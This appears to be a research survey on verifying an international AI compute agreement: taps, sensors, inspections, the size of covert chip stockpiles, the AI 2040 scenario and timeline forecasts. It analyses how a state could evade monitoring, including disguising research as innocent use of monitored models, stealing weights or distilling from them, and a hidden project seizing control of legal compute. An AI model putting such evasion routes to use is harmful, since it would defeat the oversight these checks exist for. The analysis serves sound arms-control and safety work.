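The security features in the first row already partly exist. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unauthorized software, and confidential computing keeps data encrypted while allowing the chip to prove which program it is running. Cloud customers want these features to protect their data, so some leading chips include them.

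Inspectors can use sensors to check a site less directly. The owner declares every job, inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs to check how much computation each one takes, and power meters indicate how much computation the whole site performed. If the site performed more computation than the declared jobs require, it did something the owner did not declare.

Measurement error makes training runs difficult to check, especially at larger sites. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a 1 percent error leaves 10^23 FLOP unexplained. At a site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, the same error leaves more than 10^25 FLOP unexplained, enough to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Power meters could therefore be enough at a small site, while a very large one would also need taps or chip records.

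The three layers that rely on people can address all of the questions, including whether hidden sites exist. A technician who knows about a secret data center can report it even if no inspector has heard of it. These layers also need the least preparation. However, their effectiveness is hard to estimate, and a state could make reporting very dangerous for its citizens. Baker and colleagues examine ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but no one can reliably estimate how likely someone is to take that risk. They treat satellite images as a useful supplement that is less robust than any of the six layers.

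The case for six layers is that a state that wanted to cheat would have to evade all of them, not just the weakest. If each layer had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88 percent chance. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because taps and sensors both need trusted clusters to analyze their data, and whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same staff. In the extreme case where the three technical layers succeed or fail together, and so do the three human ones, the combined chance is only 51 percent. Making one of the existing layers rely on different equipment or people would then help more than adding a seventh check similar to the others.

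### What states could enforce now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) assesses how soon various agreements could become verifiable. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss, that methods would improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that an agreement might still have to cover.

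Under those assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI weapons would still be difficult to verify then, because the devices move around and their owners want to keep them secret.

Baker and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion without giving a date. They think that the human layers could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, and draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is only somewhat reassuring.

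A draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require parties to register and monitor any cluster with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The rules can be much simpler than those of an agreement that lets frontier training continue under conditions, because the draft is meant to stop development.

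The compute limit is very strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used more than three times the permitted compute, and the later DeepSeek models would be illegal too. The registration threshold fits the limit fairly well. At 40 percent utilization, the largest unregistered cluster, 16 H100s, would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and need five years to reach the limit of 10^24.

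Better methods would take about two years longer to offset MIRI's limit than a limit of 10^25 FLOP if efficiency triples each year, or one year longer if it grows tenfold each year. By Shavit's method, MIRI's limit would also require ten times as many inspections, or about 2,300 inspectors for 30 million H100e. MIRI's restrictions on research might slow how quickly methods improve, but they would be harder to verify than the compute limit because much of the research leaves no physical trace.

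MIRI considers its draft technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, which seems to contradict the Oxford finding that rules on data centers are not yet verifiable. The difference is mostly in whether the chips keep running. If nobody can confirm what a registered cluster is doing, the parties can switch it off, and inspectors can use cameras and power meters to check that it stays off. The owner does not yet have a way to keep serving customers while proving that no training is taking place.

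### Secrecy, cost and trust

The most serious objection to inspections is that they could expose the owner's secrets, such as model weights, customers' conversations and, in some cases, military work.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which the parties would build and guard together, to check training runs without revealing a company's secrets. The company's own data center would produce hashes of its code, data and weights as it worked. The company would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where software would confirm that they match the hashes and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the site. The other state could also keep its test questions secret, since neither side would see the other's data.

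*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes keeping the confidential data inside the monitored facility. Network taps would record what the chips send each other and give the inspecting state only hashes of this traffic. That state could then challenge the owner to put a random selection of the original data into a sealed evaluation system on the site, which would report its findings in a format agreed beforehand.

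Sealed systems protect a model's weights better than they protect ideas. If a flaw let 1,000 bits a second escape, a model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak, while a page of text describing a new training method would take less than a minute. Governments would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Shavit suggests a partial solution for owners who object to having inspectors on site. The owners could remove a server's storage and send the rest of the server to a neutral place for inspection. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting the data centers doesn't reveal anything about that equipment.

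The cost of the equipment, at least, is probably a smaller obstacle. Cankaya thinks owners will accept a system that costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $10 billion data center, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a site and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, or under $1 million in this example.

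Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, and Cankaya expects that tapping it would require a gradual rollout. Owners would also lose some computing time to record-keeping and need to store many checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each. Shavit points out that companies would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and that very strict verification has sometimes made states less willing to comply with arms control agreements.

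Trust in the equipment is harder to establish. China has little reason to believe a report from a security feature inside an American chip, and the United States would be equally wary of a report from a Chinese chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Adding new security features would also require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and chips with these features would take several years to become a large share of the total.

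The usual reply is to put the checks in simpler devices outside the chip. A tap doesn't need the newest manufacturing technology, so the two states could make it together in an older factory. In Cankaya's design, several devices from different supply chains would compute the same hashes, and each state would rely on the ones it had made, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. The only shared parts would be simple analog components that both sides could inspect. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the equipment after installation, so some people from each side would still need access to the site.

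False alarms could also damage trust. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computing jobs a day. If innocent faults caused a mismatch in one job per million, even one million checks a day would produce a false alarm every day on average. A state that treated each alarm as cheating would soon leave the agreement, but one that ignored them would give its rival an excuse for real violations. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, then agreeing on a series of steps that reveal more and more until both sides can tell a fault from a violation.

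Detection does not have to be certain to discourage cheating. Cankaya applies a rule from computer security, under which a rational cheater stops when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If the penalty for being caught is ten times what the state hopes to gain, a detection probability just above 10 percent is enough to deter it. This works well for small violations, but less well if leaders believe that a secret lead in AI would be decisive. No penalty may then look large enough, and the inspecting state would want a detection probability close to 100 percent.

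Inspections could also give governments more power than they need. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification systems could centralize information and control, particularly if a device that monitors chips can also shut them down. They propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### What engineers have built

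By late 2026 the technology was at the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo was building a system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs some of the work to check it, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The firm was also working on power analysis, tap design and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been cleared.

Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. The site's most valuable feature is probably the group that tries to break the equipment. This group has government funding, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Published failures would help the two sides of an agreement estimate how likely the system really is to detect a violation.

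These experiments are small. A rack holds dozens of chips, while the largest data centers have the equivalent of more than a million H100s. The field is also small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers. A workshop in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to a summary from the AI safety organization FAR.AI (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support the work.

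Much of the remaining work is in software and analysis. Baker and colleagues list the problem of using all the data that passes between a cluster's chips to show that the cluster ran only the declared job. Researchers also need better ways to predict how much power a job should draw, and tests for whether code and data are what the owner claims. Engineers have yet to produce suitable taps and sensors in quantity, tamper-proof server enclosures, or small clusters that rival states would both accept.

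Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace some of this equipment. They use mathematics to prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. For now, Cankaya treats them as a backup to adopt if they become practical.

Governments could help by deciding what they want to verify, because engineers otherwise risk building the wrong tools. Amodo gives three examples of claims that might need proof: that a cluster is only running models, that it is running a particular model which passed its safety tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Some tools work for several of these claims, but others work for only one. Cankaya proposes recording enough to identify every individual computation, because totals alone cannot show whether a model broke a rule about its use. AI forecasters need much less, mainly a verified total for each large training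 run.

Estimates of how long all this will take range from weeks to five years, partly because they refer to different things.

| Source | What has to be ready | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Installation of a system built from existing components | Weeks or months, as a design goal |
| Harack and colleagues | Design, construction and installation of devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused effort |
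| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | Technology for a US-China agreement | One to two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification of rules on data centers in general | A few years, with five in the main assessment |
| Harack and colleagues | New security features in a large share of chips | Several years |

The middle estimate is for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The estimate comes from *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief online summary that does not explain how the planners reached it.

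The shortest estimates are too optimistic for a complete system. Harack and colleagues suggested in July 2025 that devices outside the chip might take several months, and more than a year later the leading projects were still testing racks. That is weak evidence against their estimate, since no government had made the focused effort they assumed. Even good devices would have to survive attacks by skilled opponents. Two rival governments would then have to approve the design, install it at hundreds of sites and agree on how to handle alarms. A first version covering the largest data centers seems possible in one to two years if both governments pay for the work and treat it as urgent. Covering smaller sites and older chips would take longer.

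The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. An agreement could begin without them, but it would be expensive. A pause today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a nonspecialist's survey (David (in Somerville), 2026). Verification would let the owners turn the chips back on. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of the two Colossus sites, so keeping that capacity idle would waste as much as $1.25 billion a month. Governments could fund many verification pilot projects with that much money, and they could start them without a treaty.

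## A covert project under a US-China agreement: the AI 2040 model

Switching off every registered data center would still leave the chips that inspectors had not found. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published estimate of what a government could do with them. It estimates that a covert Chinese project would probably need more than a decade to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. The reliability of that estimate depends mostly on where the project would get its methods, because having few chips would severely hinder inventing new methods but would hinder using other people's much less.

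### The agreement in the scenario

*AI 2040* is a story in which governments adopt Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. The two governments take joint control of new chip production, trace existing chips through customer records, and move those chips to data centers that the other side can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text.

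After a temporary shutdown, companies may train stronger models again, up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. They then use those AIs, confined to guarded data centers, to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

*AI 2040* calls for most of the progress before then to come from adding chips, while regulators hold back better methods. All AI research becomes public, so that each government can object to work it considers dangerous. Anyone could see the training code, model designs and scaling results that a company's own researchers see (Cotra 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). People running a covert project could read all of this too, but it would not give them more chips, so the legal projects would pull further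 ahead as the legal stock of chips grew.

### How many chips could stay hidden

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half goes to AI research and development. The total is ten times the stock at the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Chip sales have been growing slightly faster than that, so the total is plausible.

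The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval). Out of 200 million H100 equivalents worldwide, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, about as much as Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025.

The estimate assumes that the United States enforces its side of the plan competently, and the upper end would be higher if it didn't. It also counts chips as hidden if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if it strongly suspects one. One author adds that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, presumably meaning detection after the deal begins.

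Two other estimates give a rough check on the range. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which would be 0.33 percent of the 2029 stock, well inside the range. But the Chinese government would have to collect those chips from many owners, and some would have failed by 2029. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement. That is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, which is a similar range.

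China could start diverting chips earlier than AI 2040 assumes, but the benefit would be limited because chips hidden in 2026 would be old by 2029 and a small part of the world's total. If the world's stock grows 2.2-fold a year, more than half of all chips in 2029 will have been made in the previous 12 months.

The published interval covers only a Chinese project. By Zakaria's count, China had access to about 14 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If it still has that share in 2029, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding a tenth of its own. The United States has far more chips, so an American project that hid a tenth of the country's compute could be several times larger. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an estimate of a covert American project too.

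### From less compute to a slower takeoff

A project with less compute can run fewer AI researchers during takeoff and test fewer of their ideas. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the compute makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

If the relation is a power law, a project with r times less compute has a takeoff that is slower by a factor of

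r^b, where b = log₁₀ 6 = 0.78.

An exponent of 1 would mean that research speed is proportional to compute, and an exponent of 0 would mean that compute makes no difference. The authors' interval corresponds to exponents from 0.54 to 0.90. Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden share as 1.5 percent of the world's chips, close to the top of the published interval. In that case r is 1/0.015, or 67, and takeoff is slower by

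67^0.78 = 26 times.

That compares the covert project with the whole world, but no single company would have had all the world's chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The table applies the power law to both figures, and to a stock of 500,000 H100e compared with all the compute used for AI research in the scenario.

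| Covert project compared with | Times less compute | Takeoff slower by | Using the authors' 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project with ten times its compute | 10 | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 times |
| A leading company before the deal | 30 | 14 times | 6 to 22 times |
| The whole world, if it has 1.5 percent | 67 | 26 times | 10 to 44 times |
| All AI research compute, if it has 500,000 H100e | 200 | 62 times | 18 to 120 times |

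Only the first row is the authors' own estimate. The others extrapolate well beyond the tenfold reduction they considered, so takeoff could be slower or faster than those rows show. With very few chips, compute might become the only constraint on research, which would push the exponent toward 1 and slow takeoff further. But ideas from outside would reach the project however few chips it had, and would make up a growing share of its progress.

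Converting these multipliers into dates also requires an estimate of how long takeoff would last with full compute. A 26-fold slowdown would stretch a six-month takeoff to 13 years and a one-month takeoff to just over two years. The claim that a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade therefore holds only if takeoff with full compute would last at least five months, or a full year if the slowdown is at the low end of its interval.

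The multiplier also applies only to takeoff. It does not cover the years before AI can do most of the research, when human researchers matter more and progress may depend less on compute.

### Why the scenario takes fourteen years

One branch of *AI 2040* follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e. A reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion calculated that it would match the best human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why it would take so long when the leading companies had been only about a year away in 2030. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the project has 500,000 H100e in a world with 200 million.

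Taking 14 years to do one year's work is a 14-fold slowdown, the same as in the table's second row. The two figures are consistent if a leading company had about 15 million H100e, or 15 percent of the compute then used for AI research. That seems reasonable, though the comparison applies the takeoff multiplier to a period that is mostly before the project reaches expert level.

The covert project's timeline depends heavily on the size of its small stock of chips. With AI 2040's median estimate of 1.5 million H100e, the power law makes research 2.4 times faster, which shortens the timeline from 14 years to about six. With 1.5 percent of the world's compute, or 3 million H100e, it falls to three and a half years. This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's statement that a project of that size would need more than a decade. Either extra chips help less than the power law implies, or his estimate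 applies only to a smaller stock.

A larger project would also be easier to find, which may be why AI 2040 uses 500,000. But a government deciding whether to sign the agreement would also want the dates for the median stock.

### When the methods come from outside

The calculation so far assumes the covert project does its own research. At the other extreme, if the project discovers nothing and copies whatever it can read, the threshold model gives a rough estimate of how long it would have to wait.

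When the deal begins, the leading company is about a year from superintelligence. If its effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, fivefold from chips and threefold from methods, it still needed 15 times as much as it had. A covert project with 30 times less compute is 30 × 15 = 450 times short. If it cannot get more chips, it has to wait until methods are 450 times more efficient. With methods improving a-fold each year, this takes

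ln 450 / ln a years.

| Yearly gain from methods the project can copy | 30 times less compute | 67 times less | 200 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 2-fold | 9 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

The number of chips now makes much less difference. If methods improve threefold a year, a project with nearly seven times as many chips as another finishes less than two years sooner. How fast methods improve matters far more. For the project to take 14 years, as it does in the scenario, methods would have to improve only a little more than 1.5-fold a year.

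That is slow by recent standards, but possible if regulators are slowing research. Patel and Han's controlled tests found that improvements in pretraining methods and data together produced less than a twofold gain a year, even without such regulation. Most other estimates are higher, and at threefold a year the covert project would finish around 2035, before the legal projects are allowed to.

A real project would copy methods and do some research of its own, so it would be faster than either calculation alone suggests. Failing chips would slow it down. One participant in the discussion believes most AI chips break after about five years of use, while MIRI's researcher knows of no good estimate. If half the chips failed every five years, a quarter would be left after ten. At twofold annual gains, the project would need two more years to make up for the loss.

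### Published methods and stolen weights

Public research is a weakness of the plan, since anyone secretly breaking the deal could read it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the example of researchers coming close to a model that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Such a model would be very valuable to the economy but also "a huge gift" to any covert project. If training efficiency were otherwise doubling every year, one published discovery that made training ten times more efficient would save the project more than three years.

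AI 2040 predicts that publication will slow research as well as spread it, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. Critics reply that researchers like to publish, and that Google DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let them publish to hire them. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project's discussion, co-author Romeo Dean found this persuasive and accepted that most of the slowdown in methods has to come from regulation, not transparency. This concession is significant because the scenario's long delay depends on that slowdown.

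Stolen weights could do more damage than published methods. In the scenario, the covert project spends about 13 of its 14 years reaching the level of the best human experts. The legal companies have models that good by the mid-2030s, and anyone who stole one could skip most of the remaining wait and immediately run many copies as researchers. The last step to superintelligence might take longer than the scenario's one year, because the thief would not have the better methods available in 2043, but the total delay would still be much shorter.

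To prevent the theft of model weights, the plan limits the data centers' network connections so severely that copying them out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. Larsen says the plan can survive a longer initial pause while governments improve their security. But it depends on those governments eventually agreeing on whether theft is still possible.

A covert project could also train its own model on the legal models' answers, a method called distillation that DeepSeek may have used on OpenAI's models. This is hard to rule out because the plan makes the legal models available to everyone. Larsen lists better limits on what a project could gain from distillation among the most important subjects for further research.

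The project could even use AI models that the agreement permits to do its research. AI 2040 expects this to be very hard to hide, since monitors would watch how people use the models. One commenter points out that the plan's documents concede that a user could disguise research as innocent conversation. The commenter adds that the plan sets a precise target for how much compute inspectors must verify, but none for how much hidden research could pass through monitored models. Without that figure, the covert project's research capacity is unknown, even if inspectors know exactly how many chips it has.

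### A far more efficient method

Some critics doubt that hardware would limit a covert project. One commenter cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. By that estimate, 1.5 million hidden H100e could run 1.5 million minds if someone found a method as efficient as the brain's. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but the comparison suggests that, with the right method, a modest stock of chips could be enough for superintelligence.

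Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* supports this. It estimates that once AI can fully automate AI research, software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. The 450-fold gain in the threshold calculation is well below this range. If the estimate is even roughly right, the world's protection from a small hidden stock of computing power comes from the time it takes to find more efficient methods, not from any physical limit.

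AI 2040 responds that this supports its plan. It argues that because methods spread to covert projects and chips do not, a world worried about efficient methods should restrict research on them and let the legal chip supply grow. The critic in the discussion wants to go much further and require security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading new results. AI 2040 is open to a stricter version if governments want it, but raises the concern that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

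Another participant argues that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories and saw an extremely efficient method before anyone else, both governments could use it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had done so. Keeping the method from the public would protect against terrorists and small companies, but not against the two governments most able to run a covert project.

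How much a small project could gain from better methods depends partly on whether those methods work at small scale. MIRI's researcher cites a study which found that about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s. This suggests that a covert project could do a lot of research with very few chips. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the measured gains came from a few methods that work best in large training runs. Both findings can be right, because the first study counts innovations while the second weighs them by their effect. A small team may be able to invent a method but need a large cluster to get its full benefit.

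Larsen would like to use this difference by encouraging research on methods that help large legal projects but do little for small hidden ones. Nobody has yet shown how a regulator could identify such methods in advance.

### If the deal collapsed

Astral Codex Ten considers the deal's collapse a bigger danger than the hidden chips. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A deal on AI would have to survive more than a decade, through several American elections.

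The researcher Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous by adding "dry tinder." Legal data centers would keep growing for years while regulators stopped them from doing the research that leads to superintelligence. If the rules failed, the data centers' owners could switch to that research almost immediately. If legal data centers had ten times as much computing power by then, and the model's relation between computing power and speed also held for increases in computing power, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two months.

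Growing the legal stock of computing power therefore reduces one of the plan's two main risks and increases the other. Any hidden project becomes relatively weaker, because 500,000 H100e are 0.25 percent of 200 million but only 0.025 percent of two billion. But if the deal broke down, there would be much less time to negotiate a new one.

AI 2040's main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would put data centers where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. This might deter a government from openly leaving the agreement. It works less well against a gradual breakdown, in which each side accuses the other of small violations but neither wants to be the first to bomb a data center.

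AI 2040 also predicts that the world will be better prepared by the time of any collapse, because expert-level AIs will have helped it for years. If those AIs make real progress on safety, a fast takeoff in 2037 might be less dangerous than a slower one in 2030. If they don't, Davidson's objection is very strong.

### Limiting chips instead of methods

One alternative is to let research on methods continue but restrict the supply of chips. A supporter in the AI Futures Project's discussion calls this "Plan A*" and thinks it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Larsen agrees that it would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. Another reply describes it as one of about five plans competing with the published one.

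The best feature of limiting hardware is that the limits are easy to enforce. A critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method for making its model "smoother" that also makes the model smarter. By the time American regulators understand the paper and contact their Indian counterparts, other companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The critic doubts that such regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two, while chips and chip factories are physical objects that governments know how to control.

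Even halving the pace at which methods improve would be useful against a covert project. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, they would improve about 1.7-fold instead. In the threshold calculation, a project with 30 times less compute than the leader would then need 11 years instead of six. But if methods would otherwise improve tenfold a year, they would still improve threefold at half the pace, and the project would need only about five years.

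The same critic proposes a harsher version that would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the deal later failed, rebuilding the industry and training new frontier models might take 10 to 20 years. Another commenter cites China's experience as partial evidence. China has been trying to build the most advanced type of chipmaking machine since about 2019 and reportedly had a prototype by 2025, but did not plan to make working chips with it until 2028. China had help from former employees of the only company that makes such machines, so a country rebuilding from nothing would probably take longer.

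AI 2040 objects to destroying legal chips mainly because doing so makes hidden ones more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions, but it might be the strongest AI project anywhere if the world had given up advanced chips. In its scenario, such a project has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient over a decade, and by 2040 it is only a few years from automating AI research.

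The critic replies that most of the hidden chips would have broken by then, and that spies would probably find the project first. A new superintelligence would also need factories and robots to gain military power, and a world without much AI would have few for it to take over. Under Plan A, a hidden project that got ahead could try to take control of a huge legal stock of chips and robots. AI 2040 says the answer is not obvious either way.

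MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors would check that the code for monitored training runs above 10^22 FLOP uses only methods on an approved list, so a covert project could not use legal clusters to test its discoveries at scale. MIRI's researcher also guesses that taking the top 500 researchers off frontier work would slow progress in methods to about a third of its pace. That would reduce a threefold annual gain in the threshold calculation to 1.4-fold, and the project that is 30 times smaller would need nearly 17 years.

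This looks like the most effective way to delay a covert project, but MIRI has not yet defined which research it would ban. The number 500 will probably become less useful as AI does more of the research, because inspectors would then have to watch models as well as people.

### Whether cheating would pay

To succeed under Plan A, a covert project must stay hidden and reach superintelligence before the legal projects do in 2040. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent and concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile.

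The length of the project affects both parts of this estimate. If intelligence agencies had a 10 percent chance of finding the project each year, it would have a 23 percent chance of staying hidden for 14 years and a 53 percent chance of staying hidden for six. Leaked methods would therefore both speed up the project's research and give the agencies less time to find it.

AI 2040 also expects detection to improve. It hopes that by 2040 AI will have produced reliable lie detectors and ways for AI auditors to inspect secret facilities without revealing anything else. One author gives lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of existing under the plan's conditions. Even without these tools, AI 2040 expects that a project with 500,000 H100e would very probably be discovered, but with less confidence.

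China could plausibly sign the deal simply to slow the United States down, as one reader suggests. Astral Codex Ten also argues that an enforced tie would suit the country that is currently behind. The reader adds that China could run a covert project on the side and still benefit from the deal if the project failed. But China would get the same benefit by obeying the deal, and cheating would put that benefit at risk, because discovery could restart a race in which the United States has far more chips.

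Leaders who expected superintelligence to give them permanent control over their rivals might still find a 10 percent chance tempting, and fear of this might lead the other side to start its own covert project.

To judge the danger, governments could supplement models with a "shadow" project, an idea MIRI's researcher discusses. International authorities would do AI research under close supervision, using only as many chips as they thought a cheater could have. The project's progress would show roughly how far a real covert project might have got. The researcher is torn about the idea because the shadow project could itself create the dangerous AI that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

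An AI company could run a safer experiment today by giving two similar research teams the same problems, but one team a tenth of the other's chips, and comparing how quickly they improve a small model. This would test the assumption behind the sixfold slowdown at a scale where a surprising result would do no harm, although it would not reproduce takeoff.

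## How much of the spread in timeline forecasts comes from hidden compute

Secret computing power probably accounts for little of the disagreement about when AI will reach dangerous capabilities. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI still has to improve and how fast it is improving. Better data on compute would still help, mostly by improving estimates of how quickly training methods are advancing.

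### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year, using a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

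In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI matching top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so his median moved at least a year closer.

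METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest single reason. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the company's 1.9-fold acceleration. That is 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up, or 72 percent, which is close to the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

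The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the data. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which would reduce AI's contribution to a factor of only about 1.3 and considerably weaken the case for 2027.

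Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
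| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods share some of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. But most of the methods extend trends in what AI can do or how useful it is, so they don't require an estimate of how many chips anyone has.

Other groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When nearly all forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the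 spread between them understates the real uncertainty, as it did with Soviet missiles.

The number of large training runs depends more directly on compute, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Investment is one of the main differences between the scenarios. By 2030, the largest training cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. By the date-shift formula, this 33-fold difference corresponds to a shift of 2.3 years at 4.5-fold annual growth.

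Missing compute figures made much less difference than the choice of scenario. Including notable models with no published training compute would raise the projected number of notable models in 2030 from 140 to 155, while the scenarios range from 68 to 310. This comparison leaves out unannounced models, though Epoch AI thinks the largest models are probably publicly known.

### METR's time-horizon trend

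Many forecasts use the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50 percent. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50 percent horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continues, they will reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) in a little over nine months and a year of work in about 22 months.

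The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, equivalent to about four months of progress.

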